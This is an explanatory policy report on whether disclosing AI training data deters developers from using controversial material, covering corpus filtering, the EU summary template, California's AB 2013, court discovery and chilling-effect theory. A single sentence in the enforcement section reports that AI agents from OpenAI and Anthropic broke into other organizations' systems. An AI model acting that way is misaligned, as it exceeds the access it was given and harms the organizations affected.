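# Does disclosing AI training data discourage developers from including controversial but valuable material?

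## The claim and its five premises

Training-data disclosure is any release of information about the material a developer uses to train an AI model, from a short public summary to access to the data itself. A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of its training material is the pretraining corpus, the text and other data on which the developer first trains the model before tuning it to follow instructions. Developers used to describe these corpora more fully than most do today, but two laws now require some disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and regulators have been able to enforce the act's duties on such models since August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.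 California's AB 2013 has required "high-level" summaries since January 2026, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Copyright suits also reveal further details in court.

One worry about this exposure is that developers will drop controversial but valuable material, making their models less knowledgeable, less well calibrated and less honest. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a study of fully transparent language models, makes a claim close to the first half of that argument. It says that legal risk and the ethical difficulty of publishing some kinds of data may make developers who open their data more cautious and restrictive about what they train on. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a meeting of 30 scholars and practitioners, describes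 legal uncertainty as a "chilling effect" on the field, meaning roughly that fear of a penalty deters lawful or valuable conduct. Both claims are judgments about incentives. *Can Open Be Too Open?* also blames legal uncertainty for a decline in open training data, but developers can release less data without training on less.

### How a developer builds a pretraining corpus

The meaning of "drop" depends on how material gets into the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, describes this process in unusual detail, with figures for most steps.

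The work begins with crawling, the automated copying of web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web, supplies much of the public training data for language models and does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality. The Olmo 3 team took 104 releases of this archive, containing 252.6 billion documents. It also ran its own crawler, which collected 238 million academic PDFs. That crawler identified itself, did not go past paywalls and obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what automated visitors may fetch.

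Other developers add material they buy, license or collect from users. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's California summary lists data from partnerships, users and human trainers, as well as public material and synthetic (machine-generated) data. A stricter approach is to take only text that anyone may reuse. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. They checked the 1,000 largest web domains in their collection and picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, and they rejected several existing datasets because they could not trust the license labels.

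The next step is filtering, the automatic removal of documents. The Olmo 3 team first removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content. They also used rules to remove documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a classifier (a program that sorts documents into categories) to keep only those in English. These steps cut the collection by 84.6 percent, to 38.8 billion documents.

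The team then removed duplicates, starting with exact copies, which made up 67 percent of what remained. Next it looked for near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and kept the most recent version from each cluster. Last, it deleted passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the collection, but kept at least one occurrence of each. About 9.7 billion documents remained, fewer than 4 percent of the original number.

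The final step is to decide how much weight to give each source. Software sorted the web text into 24 topics, among them "Politics" and "Adult Content", and split each topic into 20 tiers of quality. To find the best proportions, the team trained many small models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a set of test tasks. It then fitted a formula for each task that predicts the score from the mixture, and solved for the mixture with the best predicted average. A cap on repetition kept small domains from dominating. Within a topic, the best documents could appear up to seven times and the worst not at all. Web pages made up 76 percent of the final mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and science and software were weighted far above their natural share.

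People chose the sources, the blocklist, the thresholds and the test tasks, and software applied those choices to billions of documents that nobody read. Material can therefore be excluded from a corpus in two ways. Someone can remove a named source from a list, which leaves a trace, or someone can adjust a filter for general reasons and remove contested text along with much other material. The Olmo 3 quality classifier, for instance, gives higher scores to text that resembles instruction data, chat transcripts and plain explanations, so a thread of racist abuse would probably score low even if nobody had objected to it. For PDFs containing personal information, the Olmo 3 team asked whether the type of document was intended for the public. A leaked file with names in it would likely fail that test, even if it were valuable to historians.

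The choice of test tasks matters in the same way. When the team switched to tasks that emphasized mathematics, coding or question answering, the best mixture changed to match. If no task covers a subject, the test results give developers little reason to keep material on it in the mixture.

### Four kinds of controversial but valuable material

Controversial but valuable material is text that improves what a model knows or can do, but whose inclusion could bring a lawsuit, public anger or political pressure. It comes in at least four overlapping kinds.

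Books from shadow libraries, which are online collections copied without permission, are the standard example of legally disputed material. The Pile, a corpus that the nonprofit research group EleutherAI released in 2021, included Books3, a collection of pirated books. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that courts have so far leaned toward treating training as a transformative use of a work, which favors developers, but have been less lenient about copies that a developer obtained unlawfully. Training on a pirated copy of a novel can therefore carry more legal risk than training on a purchased one.

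Offensive material includes hate speech. A model that moderates a forum needs to recognize slurs, coded insults and the arguments that usually accompany them, and it probably can't learn this from polite text alone. Crude filtering also removes text that isn't offensive. Baack and colleagues warn that simple word blocklists can discard medical research articles that discuss anatomy.

Hazardous material is dangerous because of the knowledge it contains. Dual-use biology, such as research on how a virus spreads between hosts, can help someone design a vaccine or plan an attack. Many developers and officials therefore regard excluding such material as a safety measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Excluding this material may be justified, even though it makes the model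 less useful to some legitimate users.

Politically contested material includes leaked documents, such as the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks began to publish in 2010, and banned histories, such as accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, which the Chinese government censors. The objector is often a state, which can apply pressure in ways that a novelist or publisher can't.

These differences affect what disclosure can reveal. A list of sources exposes the use of a shadow library if the developer names it, but hate speech scattered through a web crawl would appear on the same list only as "web pages". Most of the public conflict so far has concerned books, and findings about books do not necessarily apply to virology or censored history.

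### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Disclosure makes the inclusion of particular material visible to people who may penalize it.
2. Developers respond by exclusion, rather than by concealment, licensing or open defense.
3. Some of what they exclude is lawful and valuable.
4. A model trained without it knows measurably less.
5. That loss harms the model's calibration or honesty.

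The Pile illustrates how visibility can lead to a penalty. EleutherAI published the full corpus, and *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) acknowledged that some of the documents were under copyright. Its Books3 component became a liability for developers who used the corpus, and the Pile went offline under pressure from rightsholders, as Open Future recounts in *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons*. But a complete release is the extreme case. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) judges that stating only whether a dataset contains copyrighted work is too vague to be useful to creators. Objectors who cannot identify the material will find it hard to punish anyone for using it.

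A developer whose use of controversial material is exposed can respond without excluding it. EleutherAI openly defended its use of copyrighted text, arguing in its datasheet that this was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a license. A developer can also conceal its use of the material by not mentioning it or by describing it too vaguely to identify. After a copyright suit raised Meta's use of Books3 for the first Llama model, Meta limited its account of the data behind Llama 2 to a single paragraph, as Yacine Jernite noted in Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023). A third option is to license the text, which keeps it in the dataset but adds a cost. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* does identify one way disclosure could lead to exclusion: a company that must specify how it obtained its data may hesitate to generate data on other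 platforms that forbid the practice.

Even confirming that a corpus lacks certain material does not show that the developer left it out for fear of exposure. The Olmo 3 team considers a source for pretraining only if it can yield enough text to affect a model at that scale, and saves small but valuable sources for a later stage of training. An archive of leaked cables might be left out of pretraining just because it is too small. The argument depends on the difference between what a developer includes when others can inspect the corpus and what the same developer would include if they could not, and nobody can observe both for one corpus.

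The lost text must be lawful and valuable, because otherwise harmless or desirable removals would count as losses. A developer who deletes a pirated book and buys the same title still has the book's content after paying for it. If disclosure led developers to remove only stolen copies and private medical records, most people would call that a success. The argument depends on cases in which developers give up text that they were entitled to use and that improved their models, such as the anatomy articles filtered out by a word list.

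Researchers can measure any resulting loss of knowledge by counting a model's correct answers to factual questions. A large corpus repeats the same facts many times, so removing one source may change nothing. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on their openly licensed text and found them comparable to models of similar size and training budget, such as Llama 1 and Llama 2, whose developers used unlicensed text. In smaller tests, models trained on the openly licensed text still did worse than models trained on FineWeb, a dataset filtered from the general web. EleutherAI's researchers attribute the gap to FineWeb's larger starting pool, which allows stricter selection. These results don't rule out a sharp loss on one subject, which an average over many tests can easily hide.

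Developers can also replace what they leave out. The Olmo 3 team wanted two datasets whose licenses carried restrictions, so it made its own versions using models with less restrictive terms. In short training runs, the substitute for the mathematics dataset raised scores on a standard test by 18.5 points, compared with 16.0 for the original. The substitute for the programming dataset raised scores by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for the original, although using more of it later raised the gain to 13.5. This method suits mathematics and programming because newly written exercises can teach the same skills. But rewriting cannot recover the contents of a suppressed document that the rewriting model never saw.

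The step from knowledge to calibration and honesty is a separate premise. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it states what its internal information supports and admits what it lacks. A model with less knowledge could still be honest if it admitted ignorance more often.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five held would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. Support for the first three would still matter because it would mean that developers lose useful text as a result of disclosure, but it would not establish that any model is worse.

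### Rival claims

Three rival claims predict different results from disclosure. The first is that it makes developers more secretive about their data but doesn't lead them to exclude material. EleutherAI's *The Common Pile v0.1*, an announcement of the dataset by some of its builders, says that lawsuits have not meaningfully changed where developers get their data but have drastically reduced what they say about it. The second is that disclosure removes only what should go, such as personal information. Hugging Face observed that people can ask a developer to delete their information only if they know the developer has it. The third and most optimistic claim is that disclosure widens corpora by exposing gaps and pointing to good sources. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* describes this benefit for start-ups seeking data to license.

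More than one of these could be true at once, because developers differ in how much they can hide. Tech Policy Press reported in *How big AI developers are skirting a mandate for training data transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published the EU summary in the months before regulators could enforce the duty. Groups that exist to release open corpora can hide less, so if exposure does lead developers to exclude material, it is likely to happen there. But *Can Open Be Too Open?* reports that even some of these developers now publish most of their data and train on the rest in private.

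## What disclosure laws and lawsuits make visible

The first premise holds only if outsiders can find out that a developer used a particular controversial source. They now learn about training data mainly through the EU's public summaries, California's required documentation and the inspection of data in lawsuits.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* provides a scale for comparing them. At the first level, documentation, the developer only describes its data. The description can cover features of the datasets, such as their size, contents and processing (1a), or their supply chain, meaning how, when and from whom the developer obtained them (1b). At the second level, outsiders get some form of access to the data. With membership access (2a), they can submit a document and learn whether the corpus contains it. Subset access (2b) opens part of the corpus, and full access (2c) opens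 all of it.

The paper then matches these levels to disclosure's intended purposes. A writer checking whether a developer used a particular book needs membership access, as does a person looking for their own name. No current policy requires it. The public disclosure duties in the EU and California require only documentation.

Outsiders can't easily fill this gap by prompting the model. A model may not reproduce a text it was trained on. Models can also complete a passage word for word when it was not in their training data, so a match doesn't prove that the developer used the text.

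### The EU template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every provider of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must complete. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company or group that puts a model on the EU market. The form covers data from all stages of training, whether or not anyone holds rights in it. But the act calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", and the Commission concluded that it could not demand a list of individual works.

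| Part of the template | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Overall size | One of three broad ranges for each type of data (the top range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens") |
| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether the provider has license agreements with rightsholders, and for which types of data |
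| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are already publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | The crawlers' names, purposes and behavior, the collection period, the kinds of website, and a list of the top domain names |
| User data | Whether the provider trained on users' chats or on data from its other services, and a general description of those services |
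| Synthetic data | The names of the models that generated it, if they are on the market, and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description in prose, for example of printed text that the provider digitized itself |
| Processing | The measures the provider took to respect opt-outs from data mining, and a general description of how it removed illegal content |

Only the fields for public datasets and scraped data are likely to identify a controversial source that nobody knew about. Both have thresholds.

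A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data of its type that the provider used, measured after filtering. A developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets would have to name only those that supplied more than 300 billion tokens each. A shadow library of 200,000 books, averaging 100,000 words each, would hold 20 billion words, or roughly 27 billion tokens. The developer could include that library in a general description without naming it. The Commission suggests that this description could mention copyrighted content, but does not require it.

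For scraped data, the provider must list the top 10 percent of the domain names it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized firms may list the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scrapes more than 20,000 domains only has to list 1,000. A large developer that scraped 10 million domains would have to publish a million names. A list that long would include many lesser-known sites, which makes it the most revealing item in the template.

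The rule is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), writing for the news service MLex, reported confusion over whether developers should rank domains separately for each type of data or all together, and over how they should measure size. Because video files are much larger than text files, a combined ranking by file size could push text forums down the list. Bertuzzi warned that the vague wording could encourage companies to disclose less.

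The largest gap is text from the web archive Common Crawl. The domain list covers only pages that the provider scraped or had others scrape on its behalf. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a provider that uses it names the archive but not the sites in it. Most of the Olmo 3 pretraining mixture came from Common Crawl, so the domain list would cover none of that text.

Even a complete list would name sources only by domain, such as "example.com". It would identify a website devoted to racist propaganda, but not a racist thread on a general forum or the one blog on a large hosting service that published a leaked document.

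The template reveals even less about what developers leave out. The field on illegal content expressly excludes "data selection practices", such as choosing data to make a model more capable. A developer could remove every account of a massacre, or every paper on virology, and complete the form correctly without mentioning it. The Commission also does not ask for the proportions in which a developer mixed its sources. Open Future complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that it had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, settled for broad ranges. Public summaries are therefore poor evidence of what developers exclude, even when developers complete them honestly.

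For websites below the threshold, the European Commission recommends that providers answer rightsholders and others with a legitimate interest who ask whether the provider scraped a specific domain and trained on protected content from it. This comes close to membership access, but it is voluntary and works by domain rather than by document.

### What developers wrote in the template

The duty to publish a summary has applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers have until August 2, 2027, to publish summaries for models already on the market by then. Leading developers waited until enforcement was close. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

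The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the method, which divides the template into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 1 if the information is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or obscure, then weights the score by the check's importance. The checks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness produce a transparency grade, and those for accessibility and comprehension produce a usefulness grade, which reflects whether readers could act on what they found.

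The team first tried this on the five summaries it could find in January 2026. One evaluator scored each document and another verified the scores. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, scored highest, with 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3 and 24.5 percent. Microsoft had not labeled its document as the official summary, but the team graded it because it resembled the template. Under the question about whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all laws on personal information.

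These grades measure how well a document fulfills the template, not how much it reveals. Bria AI, which makes image models, got an A for usefulness with a summary that described training only on licensed data, and the template asks very little about such data. The overall grade averages up to eight sections, only one of which covers scraping, so a developer can omit the list of domains and still get a middling grade. The evaluators also had only the documents and could not check them against the training data.

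Five days after enforcement began, AI Accountability Lab published a much larger audit, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The researchers graded 38 of the 39 summaries, mostly C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. They had trouble finding many of the summaries and complained of wording such as "may use", which leaves open whether a company did something. No provider named the websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl but did not specify which releases they had used, so readers could not look up the pages. None of the summaries mentioned any data source at issue in current lawsuits over AI training.

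By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's running table, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, 16 of them not yet graded, and listed another 46 models that appeared to need a summary. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance have now published theirs. The grades of the best-known American developers have not risen much. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, one of its newest models, received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

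OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) illustrates what such grades mean. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, for a text corpus of more than 10 trillion tokens. In the field for the top domains, OpenAI lists types of site instead of names, including technical repositories, government resources and "document-hosting and sharing services". The last phrase could describe a site where academics post their own papers or one full of pirated textbooks. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added and ticked a box labelled "other" instead of choosing "yes" or "no", and described "broad partnerships".

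xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published in July, had answered the question about domains in similar terms. The company, now called SpacexAI, issued an update in August. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names one website among the top domains, and it is X, the company's own social network.

Both companies do say they use the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" for piracy to help decide which websites to exclude. Neither says which sites it removed, or whether it removed them before or after the law required a summary.

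### Enforcement in the EU

A provider that fails to publish a proper summary risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to any company with a turnover above 500 million euros, so the largest developers could face fines in the billions. Providers must also use the official form, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

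The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright, safety and security. Mills dates them to September 1, probably the day they became public. The Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web reported in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that the Commission confirmed the requests at a briefing that day, and that it meant the questions on copyright and transparency especially for companies that had published no summary or had stayed away from voluntary talks.

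The AI Office has more urgent matters than training data to deal with. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that she was speaking after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organizations' systems. However, the AI Accountability Lab notes press reports that the AI Office is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries.

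Even strict enforcement could miss a false summary. The European Commission states that the AI Office will supervise the summaries without checking whether a provider used specific content. The office can object to an empty field, but it will not search a corpus for a particular book to verify a completed one. A lawsuit or an employee would be more likely to expose a false summary, and the AI Office has a whistleblower tool that an employee could use.

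### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released to the state's residents since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and those made for national defense and available only to federal bodies. The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve topics that a developer must address on its website. Four concern the origin of the data:

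- the sources or owners of the datasets
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used it

Another five concern its contents:

- the number of data points, which can be a range
- their types
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information

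The remaining three are how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data.

Read literally, the item on "sources or owners" goes further than the EU template because it has no size threshold, so a developer would have to name a shadow library no matter how small its share of the corpus. But the law requires only a "high-level summary". According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the first draft required "a description", and legislators weakened the phrase after opponents objected that the bill was vague and did too little to protect trade secrets.

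Developers have used the latitude that California's disclosure law gave them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs. It mentions "trillions of tokens", data that "may be protected by copyright" and collection that began in about 2018, but it doesn't name any dataset or website.

Anthropic addressed each topic separately and gave more context. It wrote that it gathers public web pages with a general-purpose crawler, that personal information is present only "incidentally", and that it uses tools to obscure sensitive data. The law firm Goodwin compared the two postings in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and found that neither company identified a specific dataset. Both companies seem to have read "high-level" as applying to each of the twelve items. xAI, which is challenging the law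 in court, also posted a document that names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI.

Such a posting can reveal little, as the answers on copyright show. Nearly every recent web page is automatically under copyright, so any developer that trains on the open web has to answer that its data may include protected work, whether or not it used a shadow library.

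California's penalties are also much weaker than the EU's. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and enforcement would likely come through the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. A private plaintiff would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure itself, which is harder than showing that a developer copied a book. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that full disclosure can invite copyright and privacy suits. A developer might reasonably prefer to publish little and risk the smaller penalty, without changing its training data.

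### Inspection in court

American lawsuits can open much more of a corpus to inspection. In discovery, the pretrial stage when each side obtains evidence from the other, a judge can order a developer to open its training data to the plaintiffs. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, filed in 2023, a federal court allowed data owners to inspect the company's training data for unauthorized use of their work. On the scale above, such an inspection approaches full access, which neither disclosure law provides.

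Few people get that access. Courts usually issue a protective order that bars lawyers and experts from revealing what they saw, and the parties file sensitive evidence under seal. The public learns of this evidence only if a judge unseals it or describes it in an opinion, or if the case reaches an open trial. If the parties settle early, the details may never become public.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* notes that an inspector without technical training might search the corpus only for exact strings of words. Such a search would miss a translated or paraphrased copy of a book, or one with enough typing errors.

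Discovery is also more likely to reveal some kinds of controversial material than others. It is available to people with a legal claim, and in disputes over training data these have mostly been copyright owners. A reader offended by hate speech in a corpus, or a foreign government that objects to a history it has banned, would usually have no claim that could give them access to the data. The risk that a lawsuit will reveal a developer's sources is therefore greatest for books, news and other commercial writing. This can be costly even if the evidence is not made public, because the plaintiffs who see it can demand damages.

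### One website under each regime

In 2025, Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it scraped users' comments to train its Claude models. If the allegation is true, how the comments entered the training data determines whether the EU summary should reveal their use.

If Anthropic's own crawler collected Reddit comments in quantity, reddit.com would almost certainly fall within the top tenth of scraped domains, and Anthropic would have to list it. But the AI Accountability Lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. If the comments came from Common Crawl, Anthropic would only have to name the archive. A reader who knew the exact release could check whether it contained pages from Reddit, but not whether those pages passed Anthropic's filters. If the comments came from a data broker's private dataset that was not publicly known, Anthropic would only have to give a general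 description.

The template would reveal even less about licensed data. The public knows about Google's expanded partnership with Reddit because Google announced it in 2024. The template would require Google only to confirm that it has license agreements and that they cover text.

One other field could help Reddit directly. Providers must name their crawlers, and a website's owner can look for those names in its server logs. The owner could then see which pages a crawler requested, but not whether the developer trained on them. OpenAI lists GPTBot, for example, while the lab found that some companies, such as Mistral, had left out their crawlers' names. The field exposes a developer more to the owners of the sites it crawls than to the public.

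Anthropic's posting under California's law mentions a web crawler and public web pages but no individual sites. Reddit could ask Anthropic directly, as the Commission recommends, but Anthropic could decline to answer. Reddit's remaining option is the lawsuit, in which its experts might get permission to search the training data for Reddit users' comments and find a definite answer. Reddit did not need a public summary to sue. None of the leading developers had published one at the time, according to Tech Policy Press.

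A small archive of leaked diplomatic cables would be harder to trace. It might hold too little text to reach the top tenth of domains, and even if it did, a start-up could leave it out of its disclosure. It would probably also be in Common Crawl, along with millions of other sites. Its operators want people to read it, so they would have little reason to sue. The government whose cables were leaked would object, but neither disclosure law gives a government a way to search a developer's corpus for them.

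### Exposure on paper and in practice

If every large developer fully complied with the EU rules, outsiders could identify the biggest public datasets in a corpus and many of the websites the developer itself had scraped, but almost no individual works. This information would be enough to embarrass a company that had sent its crawler to a piracy site or a racist forum, but not one that had taken the same pages from Common Crawl. Developers would therefore have a reason to change how they obtain controversial material, which is easier than giving it up.

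Even this much exposure was still rare in December 2026. The leading developers describe their data only by category, so readers of their summaries cannot tell whether a developer used a given book, site or archive. The most informative summaries come from small open projects such as Apertus and the French developer Pleias. The first premise is therefore strongest for developers who have chosen to be open, and for the books and journalism that rightsholders sue over. It is weak for hate speech, hazardous science and political documents in the corpora of large companies. If those companies have already dropped such material for fear of exposure, they were reacting to lawsuits or to the prospect of future disclosure, since the summaries published so far would not have revealed it.

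The AI Office could change this without a new law. The template already requires the list of domains, and the office can demand corrections from providers who leave it out.

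## What counts as a chilling effect

If the AI Office makes developers name the sites they scrape, some will probably remove a few sites first, but not every removal would be a chilling effect. A chilling effect occurs when fear of a penalty, exposure or disapproval deters lawful or valuable conduct, even though the penalty targets something else or has an uncertain reach. In corpus selection, this means that a developer leaves out lawful and valuable material it would otherwise have used, because it fears what others will do if they find out. Whether a removal qualifies therefore depends partly on the developer's motives, which outsiders cannot observe directly.

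### Fear of punishment and pressure to conform

Legal scholars usually start from Frederick Schauer's account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). Courts make mistakes, and nobody can predict their rulings with certainty, so even lawful speech carries some risk of punishment and a larger risk of having to pay for a defense. Some people therefore stay silent. Schauer called it benign when an obscenity law discourages obscene publications, as it is meant to, but he worried that such laws also discourage protected speech. He considered that loss worse than mistakenly allowing some unlawful speech, and concluded that legal rules should err on the speaker's side.

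A developer that buys a million books and trains on them is in a similar position. American courts have leaned toward treating training as fair use, but a later court could disagree, and copyright damages grow with the number of books.

In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) calls the fear-based account narrow and empirically weak. He traces it to the economic analysis of law popular in the 1970s, which assumed that people rationally calculate legal risk. In his view, people who are unsure how to act look for the relevant social norm and follow it. Sometimes they censor themselves, but more often, Penney argues, they speak or act more conventionally. A chill can therefore change what people produce as well as reduce how much they produce.

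If Schauer is right, a developer that dropped a collection of books for fear of a lawsuit should restore it once courts rule that the use is lawful, but if Penney is right, the developer may keep leaving it out because its competitors do. Public summaries could help spread such a norm. OpenAI and xAI both write that they consult the same American list of piracy markets when they exclude websites, and a smaller developer could copy the practice without assessing its own legal risk.

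Some experimental evidence suggests that visibility alone can push people toward a norm. *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) reports online experiments, run in the United States in 2021 and 2023, that asked participants for their views on gender and race and whether they would publish them. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish. Participants who knew that their answers might become public also expressed less conservative views. None of them faced a legal threat. These findings may not apply to a company choosing among datasets, because the participants were individuals stating opinions, while a company has legal advice, budgets and product sales to consider.

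Skeptics think lawyers invoke chilling effects far more readily than they demonstrate them. Schauer himself conceded in 1978 that his assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable", as the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* recounts. Studies of internet users after the 2013 leaks about government surveillance have since suggested that he was too pessimistic. Leslie Kendrick, a legal scholar whom Penney cites, argues that the theory is not a good reason to reject strict liability for speech, meaning liability without proof of intent. Her main objection is that, although some rules plausibly deter lawful speech, it is much harder to show that one rule deters more of it than another. Suneal Bedi's *The Myth of the Chilling Effect* (2021) is more dismissive.

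Doubts about reported chilling effects matter here because the people who report them often have an interest in being believed. A company that dislikes a disclosure rule gains by predicting that the rule will damage its products, and it loses nothing by doing so.

### What would show a chill in corpus selection

A developer may drop data after a disclosure law takes effect for reasons other than a chilling effect, and some removals are what lawmakers wanted. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a court brief defending California's law, points out that parents care whether developers trained their children's chatbots on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse images. A developer that deletes such images before describing its data has only stopped doing something harmful. Pirated books are a harder case because the copy is unlawful but the text may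 be valuable.

Developers would remove other material because of the cost of paperwork. xAI told the court in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that full compliance might require it to find, collect and summarize information about the datasets behind every model it had released. A developer might drop a small archive because documenting it costs more than the archive is worth. That would be a loss, but it would affect uncontroversial sources as much as controversial ones, and a shorter form would fix it.

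Developers who invoke trade secrecy fear that competitors will copy a good source, not that people will object to it. xAI predicted that if it revealed details about its datasets, rivals "would immediately move to acquire the sources they are missing". If so, disclosure would spread useful material from one corpus to several. It could still make developers less willing to pay for unusual sources, because rivals would soon share the benefit. But that would apply to uncontroversial sources, such as tax manuals, as much as to controversial ones, such as banned histories.

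The most direct evidence of a chilling effect would be an internal message in which someone proposes dropping a lawful and useful source because the company would have to name it. Without such a message, researchers could compare what developers include when they must disclose more or less about their sources. The EU template allows this comparison because its list of domains does not cover text from Common Crawl. If a company removes a controversial site to avoid disclosing it, the site should disappear from the company's own crawl but remain in the text it takes from Common Crawl. If the company considers the site worthless or unlawful to use, the site should disappear from both.

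The 3 percent threshold for naming public datasets allows a similar test. If developers fear naming controversial datasets, they should use slightly less of them, and an unusual number of these datasets should fall just below the threshold. Both tests require access to corpora that most large developers keep private. A positive result on either test would also suggest that the models had lost little, because developers would still be training on much of the same text.

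### A model of the decision

The logic of the chill is easier to check with numbers. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to include one source, which is worth an amount *b* to it. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders learn of the source's use, *q* the chance that someone then acts on the knowledge, for instance by suing, and *L* the loss if they do. A developer that cares only about average outcomes includes the source if

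*b* > *p* × *q* × *L*.

Suppose a source is worth $2 million to a developer. If outsiders learn about it, there is a 10 percent chance that someone acts, which would lose the developer $100 million. When the chance of outsiders learning about it is 10 percent, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $1 million, so the developer keeps the source. If a disclosure law raises the chance of outsiders learning about it to 50 percent, the expected loss rises to $5 million and the developer drops it.

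The loss can be this large even if the use is lawful. If defending a lawsuit costs $10 million and there is a 15 percent chance that a court wrongly awards $600 million, the average loss from being sued is $100 million, made up of $10 million in defense costs and $90 million in expected damages. This example illustrates Schauer's point about legal error.

With these figures, the law would change a developer's decision only about sources worth between $1 million and $5 million. The developer would drop a source worth $500,000 and keep one worth $6 million with or without the law. A chill of this kind therefore first removes sources of middling value to the developer, though their value to the public may be higher. For example, a model that answers questions about a censored massacre accurately might be important to historians and exiles who bring the company almost no revenue.

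The developer has two options besides including the source openly or leaving it out. It could buy a license, say for $1.5 million, which would remove the legal risk. Or it could conceal its use of the source by describing its data so vaguely that the chance of discovery stays at 10 percent. Under a disclosure law, however, it could be fined for an inadequate summary. If there is a 1.5 percent chance of a $50 million fine, the expected fine is $750,000.

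| Option | Net benefit without a disclosure law (*p* = 0.1) | Net benefit with a disclosure law (*p* = 0.5 if the developer complies) |
|---|---|---|
| Use the source without a license | +$1 million | −$3 million |
| License it for $1.5 million | +$0.5 million | +$0.5 million |
| Conceal its use from the regulator | Not needed | +$0.25 million |
| Exclude it | $0 | $0 |

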